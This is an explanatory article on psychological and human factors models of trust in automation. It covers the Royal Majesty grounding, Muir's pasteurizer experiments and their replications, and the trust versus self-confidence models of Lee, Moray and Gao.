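# Psychological and human factors models of trust in automation and AI

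## Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Researchers who study trust in automation try to explain why people trust machines and when that trust affects whether they use them. The field belongs mainly to human factors, the discipline in which psychologists and engineers study how people work with equipment. The first models, from the 1980s, dealt with operators of industrial plants. Researchers have since applied the same ideas to cars, decision aids and chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and generate answers).

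Lee and See's widely cited 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines automation as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Autopilots and search engines both fit this definition. When automation takes over a process, the person who used to run it often stays on to monitor it and take over when needed, a role engineers call supervisory control. Bainbridge (1983) found it ironic that a designer may regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, yet still count on that operator to step in when conditions turn abnormal.

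A supervisor cannot check everything a machine does without losing the benefit of automation. According to Lee and See, trust guides people's reliance on automation that is too complex for them to understand completely. Their review describes one case in which trust led people to rely on automation too much and another in which they relied on it too little.

### A ship and a paper mill

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on June 9, 1995. The next night it ran aground about ten miles east of Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The grounding injured none of the 1,509 people on board, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), reconstructs the voyage almost watch by watch.

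About 52 minutes out of port, the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose. The receiver lost its satellite signal and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from a known starting point, speed and heading. The estimate did not account for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship west. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but as the NTSB explained, the autopilot's program did not check for that mark, and the autopilot kept steering by the wrong position.

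Nobody noticed for about 34 hours (Lee and See give 24). The receiver stood in the chart room, away from the main console. It chirped for one second and then displayed two small codes, SOL and DR. The watch officers all knew what the codes meant, and all testified that they had not seen them. They plotted the ship's position by hand every hour but took the coordinates from the GPS, so the chart always agreed with the screen. An alarm was meant to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate drifted more than 200 metres apart, but both now came from dead reckoning with the same speed and compass readings, so they matched. A separate radio navigation system showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier, but the officers had not deliberately cross-checked against it.

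On the last evening, lookouts reported red lights that are not normally visible from the proper lane. The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing. When the captain asked whether he had seen an expected buoy, he had not, but he said yes because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". A lookout then reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the officer again took no action.

The NTSB listed the officers' "overreliance" on the automated bridge first in its statement of probable cause, but it also cited inadequate training, poor design and the second officer's failure to respond. The case is therefore about more than trust, because a loud alarm that kept sounding would have alerted the crew shortly after departure, however much they trusted their GPS.

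Lee and See illustrate the opposite failure with some mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. The example comes from the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*. Her fieldwork covered eight workplaces, including three pulp mills, according to Management Today's *I wouldn’t bank on IT* (1988). In *Short-Circuiting New Technology*, Zuboff described how workers in newly computerized mills spent most of their time in control rooms watching a process on screens.

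Passages from the book collected in Burton-Jones's *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?* suggest why. Workers felt that they could no longer see or touch their work, and operators felt a "blunt mistrust of the electronic data". One worker explained that a person had to know what a number on the screen meant to learn to trust the technology. These interviews describe in detail how the change felt, but they don't help estimate how much of the rejection came from mistrust.

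### Keeping three ideas apart

In everyday speech, "trust" can mean an opinion, a quality of the thing trusted or the act of depending on it, so researchers need separate words. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person can be harmed. The person who trusts is the trustor, and the person, machine or organization they trust is the trustee. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in the trustee that make trust warranted, while *perceived* trustworthiness is what the trustor believes about those qualities. Reliance is the behaviour of using the machine or acting on its output.

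The navigation system aboard the Royal Majesty became untrustworthy within an hour of departure. The officers continued to rely on it as much as before, and their trust in it apparently did not change.

Trust and reliance can also diverge, so use of a system can be a misleading measure of trust in it. *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) describes a data analyst at a bank who had little or no trust in the computer system that supplied most of her information. She used it because her job depended on it, but reworked most of the calculations by hand, so a report took almost twice as long as it should have. At another bank, none of the twenty credit analysts had used a new system six months after its installation. They objected that it intruded on their own "brain" work, not that it calculated badly, and one asked why he should let a machine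 do his thinking for him.

### From belief to behaviour

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. In this framework, beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

Suppose an operator in a control room believes that the automatic controller has kept the temperature steady all month. From this and other beliefs, she comes to trust that the controller will help her get through the shift. This trust is an attitude, an evaluation with some feeling in it. She then forms an intention to let the controller handle the next batch, and she relies on it when she switches it on.

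An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but still not rely on it. A valve may stick and the temperature jump too quickly for her to engage the controller, or engaging it may take more effort than it saves. Her intention to use it also depends on her workload and self-confidence, as well as her trust. Self-confidence here means her belief that she can do the job without the controller.

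Lee and See place trust at the attitude step for a practical reason. If researchers define trust as the act of relying, they classify the operator with the stuck valve as distrustful and record an effect of time pressure as an effect of trust.

### Attitude or willingness

Many researchers use a definition from the study of organizations. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a person's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trustor expects the other party to do something that matters to the trustor, and is willing to depend on that party even without being able to monitor or control it. Mayer and colleagues had two people at work in mind, and they specify that the trustor perceives the trustee as acting with a will of its own. An autopilot does not obviously meet this condition.

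Mayer and colleagues define trust in terms of vulnerability, which they use to distinguish it from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but nobody will take the risk of bringing him any. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she does not trust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her. Her cooperation needs no trust because she runs little risk. Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust, which is the willingness to take a risk, from the act of taking it.

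A person can trust a system by one of these definitions and not by the other. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) gives the example of a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route at rush hour but stays on her usual road. Suppose she is on her way to a job interview and is unwilling to let her arrival depend on the system. She trusts it by Lee and See's definition, since she thinks it likely to get her there on time, but for this trip she does not trust it by the definition of Mayer and colleagues. A researcher who gave her a questionnaire and one who observed her route would therefore reach different findings without either making a mistake.

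Wisniewski and colleagues propose combining the definitions of trust as an attitude and trust as a willingness. In their model, a person's willingness results from weighing their attitude against perceived risk, which the researchers extend to include whatever the person expects to gain or lose *without* the system. If a driver hears that a crash has blocked her usual road, her opinion of her navigation system need not change, but she may now be willing to follow it.

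This account is tidy and useful for planning experiments, but it differs slightly from Mayer and colleagues' model, in which perceived risk enters after trust. The trustor compares her trust with the perceived risk to decide whether to take the risk. On that reading, a driver could be willing to depend on the system, judge a particular trip too risky, and stay on her usual road. Her choice of road would then be weak evidence about her trust under either definition.

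### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Calibration, the match between how much a person trusts a system and what the system can do, matters more than the amount of trust. Someone who puts little trust in a bad system is well calibrated. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust and trust that falls short of them distrust. They add two finer measures, resolution and specificity.

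The matching terms for behaviour come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 classification of the ways people use automation badly. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation that would help. False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and when faults are rare, even an accurate alarm can be wrong most of the times it sounds. Suppose a fault is present in one of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99% of faults and sounds wrongly in only 1% of normal checks. In 1,000 checks it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore it is responding to real experience, but will eventually ignore a real fault. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with the result.

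Misuse often results from overtrust, but Wisniewski and colleagues point out that a person can judge a machine accurately and still rely on it when they should not. A driver who knows exactly how mediocre her navigation system is may follow it anyway because she underrates her own ability to find the way, and better information about the system would not help her.

Trust also has to match how the system is performing at the moment of use. The Royal Majesty's navigation system had been highly reliable for three and a half years, and the NTSB thought this record may have persuaded the officers that they no longer needed a second source of position. Their trust was reasonable as a judgement of the system's average performance, but wrong for one voyage.

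### How researchers test the models

Researchers cannot observe an attitude such as trust directly, so they infer it from rating scales and behaviour. On a rating scale, people mark how far they agree with statements such as "The algorithm helps me achieve my goals", and researchers combine the answers into a trust score. Behavioural measures record what people do, such as how often they leave the automation on or follow its advice. These measures capture reliance, and they indicate trust only if the experimenter has controlled for workload and other outside influences. Many experiments use a simplified simulation of a plant, in which participants run a few pumps or heaters by hand or automatically while the experimenter decides when a component fails. Researchers mostly analyse the results with correlation, regression and factor analysis. A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that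 describes how closely two measures move together. Near +1 they rise and fall together, near −1 one rises as the other falls, and near 0 they have no straight-line relation. A correlation does not show which measure causes the other. Regression predicts one measure, such as hours of automatic control, from several others at once, and estimates how much each contributes with the rest held constant. Factor analysis finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, on the assumption that each group reflects a single underlying quality. If people who rate a machine as competent nearly always rate it as well-meaning too, the analysis will tend to find one factor where a model may have two.

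## Muir's model and the pasteurizer experiments, 1987 to 1996

In papers from 1987 and 1994, Bonnie Muir proposed that trust in a machine has the same components as trust in a person and develops in the same order. She took the components from the sociologist Bernard Barber and the order from research on close relationships. When she and the psychologist Neville Moray tested the model on a simulated dairy plant, they found that trust developed in the reverse order.

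Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), a doctoral thesis from the University of Tsukuba in Japan, traces the model to its sources and describes two attempts to repeat the experiments. (Jieun Lee is not the John Lee who wrote the 2004 review with See.)

### Two accounts of trust between people

In 1983, Barber described trust as a set of expectations. The most general is persistence, the expectation that the natural and moral order will continue as before. The second is technical competence, such as a patient's expectation that a surgeon knows how to operate. The third is fiduciary responsibility, the expectation that people with a duty to put someone else's interests first will do so. A surgeon who operates skillfully but recommends needless operations for the fee is technically competent but fails in this responsibility.

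In 1985, John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna described how trust grows between partners. At first it rests on predictability, because one partner has seen the other act consistently. With time, and after some occasions when the other could have let them down, it comes to rest on dependability, as they stop tracking separate acts and judge the other's character. The last stage is faith, the confidence that the partner will be caring in situations the couple has never faced, so it goes beyond the evidence.

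Muir combined the two accounts in a grid, with Barber's expectations as rows and the stages of Rempel and colleagues as columns. Her own entries are abstract, such as "j has a responsible nature", where j is any person or machine. With an automatically controlled pump as the trustee, the grid might read as follows.

| Expectation | Predictability (of acts) | Dependability (of dispositions) | Faith (in motives) |
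|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Steam has heated the milk every time | Heating follows fixed laws | Those laws will still hold tomorrow |
| Technical competence | The pump has delivered the requested flow all day | It is a sound pump | It will cope with conditions nobody has tried |
| Fiduciary responsibility | The controller has never let the vat run dry | It reliably protects the plant | It will protect the plant in an emergency |

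Faith, the last column heading, fits badly because machines have no motives. Muir therefore redefined it as the expectation that a machine will perform in future situations, beyond what its behaviour so far can show. She defined predictability as the perceived consistency of the machine's actions in a given situation, and dependability as the extent to which operators can rely on the machine as a whole. These definitions make the model usable in a control room, but they omit the part of faith that mattered most to Rempel and colleagues, the belief that the other party cares.

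Muir's main prediction, based on the columns, was that an operator's trust in an unfamiliar machine would rest first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. From the rows, she and Moray expected competence to matter more than responsibility when the trustee is a machine.

### Running the dairy

The simulated plant pasteurizes raw milk, and the operator tries to produce as much good milk as possible. Jieun Lee describes a version that her group reprogrammed for the replications:

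1. Raw milk flows into a main vat.
2. A pump moves it from the vat to a heater, where steam warms it.
3. A three-way valve sorts the milk by temperature. Between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius, it goes to the output vat. Hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, while cooler milk returns to the main vat for another pass.

The operator always sets the flow and temperature of the steam by hand. In manual mode the operator also types in a target rate for the pump, and in automatic mode a controller matches the pump rate to the milk coming in. The score is the percentage of the milk leaving the main vat that gets pasteurized. The operator must also keep about 500 litres in the main vat. If the vat runs empty, the plant crashes.

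The experimenters introduced faults into the pump. Its control could be exact, wrong by a constant amount or randomly wrong, and its display could be accurate or wrong in the same two ways. These combinations gave nine versions of the plant. In the reprogrammed plant, the constant control error made the pump run 10% faster than requested, and the random control error had a standard deviation of 2% of the target.

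After each run, the operators answered questions by marking 100-millimetre lines. They rated their overall trust in the pump and, separately, its competence, responsibility, predictability and dependability. They also rated their faith in the pump, meaning how well they expected it to cope with other system states in the future.

### Faith came first

Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996) reports two experiments. According to Jieun Lee, one used graduate students with experience of process control or thermodynamics, and the other used engineering graduate students. In comparing the original with the replications, she lists six participants for the original, all men. They trained for at least seven sessions, until they scored 80%.

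The operators based their trust mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered it significantly, even a fault that had no effect on the performance of the whole system. For example, a pump might move exactly the right amount of milk but display the wrong number. Trusting a machine less while it still does its job fits poorly with the idea of calibrated trust, though it isn't obviously irrational, because an operator who sees one fault may reasonably suspect others.

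Muir and Moray also found that distrust in one function of a component reduced trust in another function of the same component, but not in an independent component of the plant or in other systems. This is consistent with Jieun Lee's thesis, which mentions that the original experiments found no significant effect for the three-way valve. The operators apparently blamed only the pump, not the valve, for the pump's faults.

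Trust also correlated strongly with use of the automation. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and worked by hand when they distrusted it, and the more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. However, the operators in Jieun Lee's comparison kept the pump in automatic mode only about 12% of the time, so the correlation was measured in people who mostly ran the pump themselves.

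To test the order of the stages, Muir and Moray used regression at several points in the operators' experience to find which of the three ratings (predictability, dependability or faith) best predicted overall trust. The faith stage is therefore the period when differences in faith best account for differences in trust between operators, whether or not their faith is high.

Faith was the best predictor at the beginning, followed by dependability and finally predictability. This reversed Muir's prediction.

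One explanation is that operators who are new to a pump have almost no record to go on, so any trust they have must be a guess about the future, and they make the same kind of guess when they answer the faith question. Ratings of predictability can only distinguish between operators once they have watched the pump for a while. On this reading, couples begin with predictability because they have usually observed each other for some time before anyone asks about trust.

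### The replications

The finding was influential, and nobody seems to have challenged it directly for more than twenty years. Then a group from Japan and the United States rebuilt the plant. They set out their plan in *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, and predicted in the abstract that faith would govern trust early on, as it had in 1996.

Jieun Lee's first experiment had 12 male students, but the analysis excluded three who crashed the plant. It appears to be the replication that she, Yusuke Yamani and colleagues published in 2021. After the participants first used the automatic pump, dependability accounted for 90% of the variation in overall trust (an R² of 0.90), faith for 45% and predictability for 42%, each taken alone. Dependability was also the best predictor after the first and last training sessions and in the experimental runs with a faultless pump.

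Because these students may have differed from Muir and Moray's engineers, the second experiment used 12 engineering undergraduates, six of them women, and excluded two who crashed the plant. The thesis drew partly on *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which reports two experiments, one of them with engineering students. In the thesis, dependability again predicted early trust best, with a Bayes factor of 65, meaning that the ratings were 65 times more probable with dependability in the model than without it. The Bayes factors for predictability and faith were 11 and 5.

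By the end of training, the Bayes factors had changed to 50 for faith, 45 for predictability and 8 for dependability. The thesis ranks faith first, though faith and predictability were nearly tied. In the faultless experimental runs that followed, dependability came first again. Long and colleagues summarize their two experiments as showing that trust starts with dependability and later builds to predictability and faith.

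| | Original | First replication | Second replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 12 (9 analysed) | 12 (10 analysed) |
| Runs with each version of the plant | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Time in automatic mode | 12% | 64% | 27% |
| Mean score | 97% | 94% | 87% |
| Best predictor of early trust | Faith | Dependability | Dependability |
| Best predictor with a faultless pump, after training | Predictability | Dependability | Dependability |

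The most striking difference is in how much people used the automation. Jieun Lee suggests that people who grew up surrounded by automation approach it differently from students in the 1980s, and start from a sense that they can count on it. She also considers that the first practice session may have knocked the participants' confidence, so that they left the pump to the controller. (John Lee and Moray had already used the same plant to study self-confidence.)

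The experiments can't isolate her generational explanation, appealing as it is, because the country, the decade, the language of the questionnaire and the pay all changed between the original and the first replication. Only the original operators could earn a bonus. The group also didn't know all the original settings. It ran the pump at 20 litres per second by default, although a picture of the original plant showed 80, and Jieun Lee thinks the larger numbers may have made faults easier to spot. Nine of the 12 participants in the first replication noticed that something was wrong, but could not tell a control fault from a display fault.

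Jieun Lee's two experiments gave mixed support to the other findings from 1996. A display with random errors lowered overall trust in both experiments, while control faults had no clear effect on it. In the second experiment, the faulty display also lowered trust in the pump's control from 81 to 69 out of 100, which supports the claim that distrust spreads within a component. The evidence that it spreads from control to display was weak. Neither experiment could test whether distrust stays within one component, because the group had dropped the questions about the valve.

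The correlation between trust and use fell from 0.31 in the first experiment to 0.09 in the second, which is indistinguishable from zero. Even the 0.31 comes from 324 runs by only nine people, and runs by the same person are not independent evidence.

In both replications, responsibility also replaced competence as the better predictor of trust in nearly every version of the plant. But the questionnaire barely preserved Barber's distinction between skill and duty, so this result doesn't show that participants saw the pump as having a duty of care. The responsibility question was whether the pump did the task it was designed for and maintained the system's volume, and the competence question was whether it performed its function properly and delivered the requested flow. Both concern performance, and in the first replication the answers correlated at 0.79.

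FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the 2021 attempt to replicate *Trust in automation. Part II* simply as "failed". That label is fair for the order of the stages but too blunt for the other findings.

### What nine people can settle

The original result comes from only six participants. With a sample that small, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a standard 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.98. A ranking of three predictors is even less certain, because it depends on the differences between such correlations. Muir and Moray's data could not have established that trust in machines begins with faith, and the finding is probably famous partly because it is surprising.

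The same calculation gives wide, overlapping intervals for the replications. With nine people, dependability's R² of 0.90 has an interval from about 0.6 to 0.98, and faith's 0.45 has one from about zero to 0.85. Jieun Lee calculated in advance that she needed ten people, but that was the number needed to detect an association between faith and early trust as strong as the original one. Showing that one predictor is stronger than another takes many more people when the predictors are correlated. After the first training session in her first experiment, for instance, predictability alone accounted for 83% of the variation in trust and dependability for 92%, and one or two different participants could have reversed their order.

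The agreement between the two replications adds only a little evidence. If the three ratings were equally good predictors, dependability would still rank first in the second sample one time in three by chance. The 2021 and 2022 papers and the thesis also share authors, a simulator and probably some data, so they are not three independent tests.

The wording of the questions is also a problem, and a larger sample would not fix it. The dependability question was how far the participant could "count on the pump to do its job", which is close to asking whether they trust it. Rempel and colleagues thought that dependability probably captured the more common understanding of trust. When two questions mean nearly the same thing, the answers to one will predict the answers to the other, whatever stage the relationship has reached. This could explain why dependability predicted trust so well at almost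 every point, but it does not explain why faith predicted trust better in 1996, when the operators answered the same questions in English.

Neither the 1996 experiments nor the replications found that trust began with predictability or ended up based on faith, as Muir had predicted. The samples are too small to show whether predictability, dependability or faith comes first, or whether there is a fixed order at all. But the results make it hard to keep assuming that trust in machines develops in the order proposed for couples.

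One reason for caution is that all these participants were students running a simulated dairy. Balfe and colleagues (2018), cited by Jieun Lee, found that predictability was an important part of professional rail operators' trust in the automation they worked with. Signallers have more reason than students to care what the automation will do next, because their mistakes can delay or endanger real trains.

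### Stages or kinds of information

Lee and See describe three bases of trust that roughly match Muir's. Performance (what the automation does) corresponds to predictability, process (how it works) to dependability, and purpose (why its designers built it) to faith. Lee and See treat these as kinds of information that people can acquire in any order, rather than as stages. People need all three to maintain an appropriate level of trust.

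This can account for the conflicting results. An operator who has read a manual but never seen the pump run knows what it is for but not how well it performs, so trust may well begin with something like faith. An operator who has watched the pump for an hour without any explanation can judge it only by what it has done. Trust may begin differently in couples and pump operators because they start with different information.

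But the reply keeps Muir's terms by giving up her main prediction, that trust develops in one particular order. Experiments could count against that prediction. If any order is possible, though, the revised model fits both the 1996 result, in which faith came first, and the replications, in which dependability came first, so neither supports it over its rivals. The revised model only lists things that trust can rest on. That list can help a designer decide what to put on a display, but it explains less than a theory of how trust grows would.

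The revised model can make a prediction if the experimenter decides in advance what information operators receive. One group could get the pump's performance record, a second a diagram of how the controller works, and a third a statement of what its designers built it to do. If Lee and See are right, a different rating should predict early trust in each group. The pasteurizer experiments did not vary the information in this way. The closest evidence is an unplanned analysis in Jieun Lee's second experiment, which looked at the moments when participants reported that they understood each part of the plant. Dependability best predicted trust in the pump once they felt they understood the pump, and faith did once they felt they understood the heater. This is consistent with the idea that the basis of trust shifts with what people know, but it comes from a dozen students and nobody predicted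 it.

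## Trust against self-confidence, 1992 to 2006

John Lee and Neville Moray proposed a model in which people use automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and otherwise work by hand. For example, an operator who turns off a pump's automatic control has to run the pump herself, so her decision depends on how well she expects to do that as well as on how much she trusts the automation.

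Suppose two operators both rate their trust in a controller at 6 out of 10. The first rates her own skill at 4 and should leave the controller on, while the second rates his at 8 and should turn it off. If the first operator practises until she rates her skill at 7, she should turn it off too, although her trust in it has not changed.

Trust alone is a poor predictor of who will use a machine. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, pooled published correlations between people's trust in automation and how much they used or followed it. The average was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation. For the 18 participants Patton lists from Lee and Moray's first experiment, the correlations ran from −0.23 to −0.17, though in so small a group they could easily be due to chance. These figures compare different people, whereas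 Lee and Moray wanted to explain why the same operator switches between automatic and manual control.

### Two faults and an incomplete recovery

Lee and Moray's first experiment, reported in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems* (1992), used a version of the pasteurizer plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which the operator could run automatically or by hand. Yang, Schemanske and Searle summarize the design in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021). Participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. The experimenters introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

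Trust dropped gradually after a fault. John Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), found that the effects of both transient and continuous faults spread over several trials. Researchers call this the inertia of trust, because a person's current trust depends partly on their earlier trust.

Lee and Moray described the inertia with a time-series model, an equation that predicts each value in a sequence from earlier values and other measurements. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, a US Air Force report, reproduce it. With the numbers rounded, it is:

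trust = 0.57 × previous trust − 0.74 × fault + 0.30 × previous fault + 0.062 × performance − 0.013 × previous performance

Trust is measured on a scale from 1 to 10, and performance is a percentage of the system's maximum possible performance. The fault is coded from 1 to 4, corresponding to average pump errors of 15, 20, 30 and 35 percent of the operator's setting.

The equation shows how much inertia trust had. With performance held constant, the largest fault lowers trust by about 3.0 points on the first trial. If the fault then disappears, trust is 0.5 points below its old level on the next trial and 0.3 points below on the one after. If the fault stays, the loss grows to 3.5 points, then 3.8, and eventually 4.1. Nearly three quarters of the damage from a lasting fault comes on the first six-minute trial. Real faults also reduce performance, which lowers trust further.

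An equation of this kind always returns trust to its old level once the faults stop and performance recovers, so it can describe a slow recovery but not a permanent loss. However, Gao and Lee (2006) report in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation* that the operators' trust did not fully recover when the pump improved.

### What the equations fitted

Lee and Moray arrived at the idea of comparing trust with self-confidence by studying how operators in the 1992 experiment responded to faults. They then tested it in new experiments, which they published in 1994 under the same title as the thesis. This time the operators rated their self-confidence as well as their trust, and the equation predicted how much they used each automatic controller. It added up four things:

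- how much the operator had used the controller on the previous trial
- the operator's trust minus self-confidence
- a fixed bias for each operator, toward automatic or manual control
- random variation.

In the thesis, this model accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used each of the three controllers. That is a close fit for human behaviour, but not all of it is due to trust and self-confidence. The first term accounts for persistence in use, since someone who has left a controller on for nine trials will probably leave it on for the tenth, whatever the reason. The individual biases account for any lasting differences between operators. The total therefore does not show how much the comparison of trust with self-confidence added.

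The equation also required each operator's ratings from the same trial, so it could describe a choice once the operator had reported her attitudes but could not forecast it from the behaviour of the plant. Lee and Moray predicted that operators would use the automation more as their trust rose relative to their self-confidence, but estimated the size of this effect, the strength of habit and the biases from the data.

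The trust equation went back only one trial because, as Moray told Raeth and Reising, adding trust and faults from two or three trials earlier had not improved its fit. This finding came from one group of inexperienced operators in one plant, and it may not hold for people who have worked with a machine for years.

John Lee's third experiment came closer to a test of the model because he changed the fault conditions. The same kind of model still described the operators' use of automation. The operators' biases also corresponded to their general attitudes toward automation, so they reflected more than variation the equation had failed to explain. A fourth experiment showed that operators monitored a controller more often when they distrusted it.

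Raeth and Reising used the coefficients Lee and Moray had fitted in 1992 to predict, by simulation, how fighter pilots would react to faulty decision aids on a bombing mission. They had no ratings of the pilots' self-confidence, so they set it at 100 minus the percentage of danger. They also updated the model every 12 seconds, although Lee and Moray had estimated it from six-minute trials. The simulated pilots behaved plausibly, but Raeth and Reising had no data from real pilots to check the results against. They acknowledged the difference in timing and called their model a preliminary step.

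### A simulated operator

Gao and Lee wanted to model how a machine's behavior leads to the operator's choice. They adapted decision field theory, in which a person's preference builds up as they consider their options, until it crosses a threshold and they decide. The original theory covers single decisions, and Gao and Lee extended it to a series in which each choice affects what the operator sees next.

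At each step, the simulated operator goes through the following stages:

1. She updates her belief about the automation's capability. If she can observe it, her belief moves a fraction of the way toward its true capability. The fraction is 1/b, where b is 1 for a perfectly clear display and larger for a poor one.
2. Her trust moves toward that belief: T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × B(n) + noise. Here T(n) is trust at step n, B(n) is the belief, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly trust changes. A small s means a lot of inertia.
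3. Her self-confidence follows the same equation, with her belief about her own manual capability in place of B.
4. Her preference for automatic control is her trust minus her self-confidence: P(n) = T(n) − SC(n).
5. If she is using the automation, she switches to manual control when P falls below −θ. If she is working by hand, she switches back when P rises above θ.

The main departure from the simple rule is the threshold θ (theta), which keeps an operator from switching as soon as her trust falls below her self-confidence. Gao and Lee took the threshold from decision field theory. It helped them reproduce a pattern in their data, in which participants typically spent either all or none of a trial in automatic control. Without a threshold, simulated operators kept switching between automatic and manual control.

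### Why the switch comes late

For example, an operator with s = 0.2 might start with trust of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the automation develops a fault, her belief in its capability drops at once to 0.4. Her self-confidence stays at 0.6, and there is no noise. At the first step, her trust falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. Each later step closes a fifth of the remaining gap between her trust and 0.4.

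| Step | Trust | Preference (trust minus self-confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.720 | 0.120 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.564 | −0.036 |
| 5 | 0.531 | −0.069 |
| 6 | 0.505 | −0.095 |
| 7 | 0.484 | −0.116 |

Her trust falls below her self-confidence at the fourth step, so under the simple rule she would switch then. With a threshold of 0.1, she switches at the seventh. Gao and Lee chose a threshold of 0.27 for their simulations. With that value she never switches, because her preference levels off at −0.2, so she keeps using a machine she believes is worse than she is. In the full model, random noise could still push her over the threshold.

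Her belief dropped at once in this example because it assumes a perfectly clear display. Gao and Lee used b = 2 for a plant that gave operators meaningful sounds and b = 10 for one that played unrelated noise. Her trust would fall below her self-confidence at the fifth step with b = 2 and at the eleventh with b = 10. A designer can therefore get operators to react sooner by improving the display, without trying to change how cautious they are.

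### Machines that people can observe only in use

The operator's belief about the automation changes differently when she has to use it to see how well it performs. Air traffic controllers can watch what a radar system shows even if they do not act on it, but nobody can tell how well a photocopier's automatic sorter works without turning it on. In Gao and Lee's model, when an operator stops using a machine like the sorter, she gets no new information about it, and her belief drifts slowly back toward what she believed at the start.

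Suppose the operator in the example above has a threshold of 0.1 and switches to manual control at the seventh step, and an engineer immediately restores the automation's capability to 0.8. If she can see this on a clear display, she switches back after six more steps. If she cannot see it, and her belief drifts back toward an initial value of 0.8 at the slow rate Gao and Lee used in their simulations, she takes 73 steps, the same as if nobody had fixed the machine.

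Gao and Lee used this distinction to explain why trust and use recovered quickly in some studies and not in others. Operators in the 1992 experiment could judge the automatic pump only while it was running. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from a simulation. Researchers could test it directly by giving two groups the same machine with the same faults and letting only one group watch the machine while working by hand.

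### How well the simulation fits

Gao and Lee compared their model with an earlier experiment by Katrina See, in which 24 people ran a simulated orange juice plant. Faults affected the automatic control in some trials and the manual control in others. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how much the participants relied on automation. It also reproduced the changes in their trust, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.90. For self-confidence, the correlations were between 0.82 and 0.86, except in one condition, where the correlation was only 0.47, largely because one participant lost confidence drastically.

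These figures also measure fit, because Gao and Lee chose the parameter values partly by searching for those that best matched the data. They acknowledged that a good fit was not a sufficient test. Their simulations in which they changed one parameter are more informative. In the condition they used for these simulations, the chosen values accounted for 79% of the variance, and removing the threshold reduced that to 6%. The data therefore strongly support the idea that people need a clear difference before they switch.

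The evidence that trust has inertia is much weaker. When Gao and Lee set s to 1, so that trust immediately matched the operator's current belief, the model still accounted for 77% of the variance. When they instead assumed a perfectly clear display, it accounted for 80%, slightly more than with the value they chose. The model includes delay in three places (belief, trust and the threshold), and these are hard to separate using only a record of when people switch. The time-series analysis of trust ratings is better evidence that trust itself has inertia.

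The simulations also suggest that the original rule describes a tendency rather than a strict cutoff. When trust and self-confidence were equal, simulated operators used automatic control about 61% of the time, because the model gave them an initial bias toward it. They used it about 95% of the time when trust was 0.5 higher than self-confidence on the 0-to-1 scale, and about 11% of the time when trust was 0.5 lower.

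### Trust from one trial to the next

Gao and Lee's equation uses the same rate, s, whether trust is rising or falling. Yang and colleagues tested how people adjust their trust after single successes and failures. Their 75 participants studied 150 pictures and then took a memory test of 40 trials. On each trial, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and made a final choice. They then learned whether that choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

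Failures lowered trust more than successes raised it, but an equation with a single rate can also produce this pattern. If a success counts as 1, a failure counts as 0 and the rate s is 0.2, someone with trust of 0.8 loses 0.16 after a failure and gains 0.04 after a success, because the failure is further from what they expected. To show that people give failures extra weight, researchers would have to compare successes and failures that were equally surprising.

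Two other results are harder to reconcile with Gao and Lee's model, in which trust depends only on how capable people believe the aid to be. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong, and a right one raised trust more when the participant had first chosen the wrong picture. The aid was equally accurate within each comparison, so people apparently judged it partly by what it had done for them.

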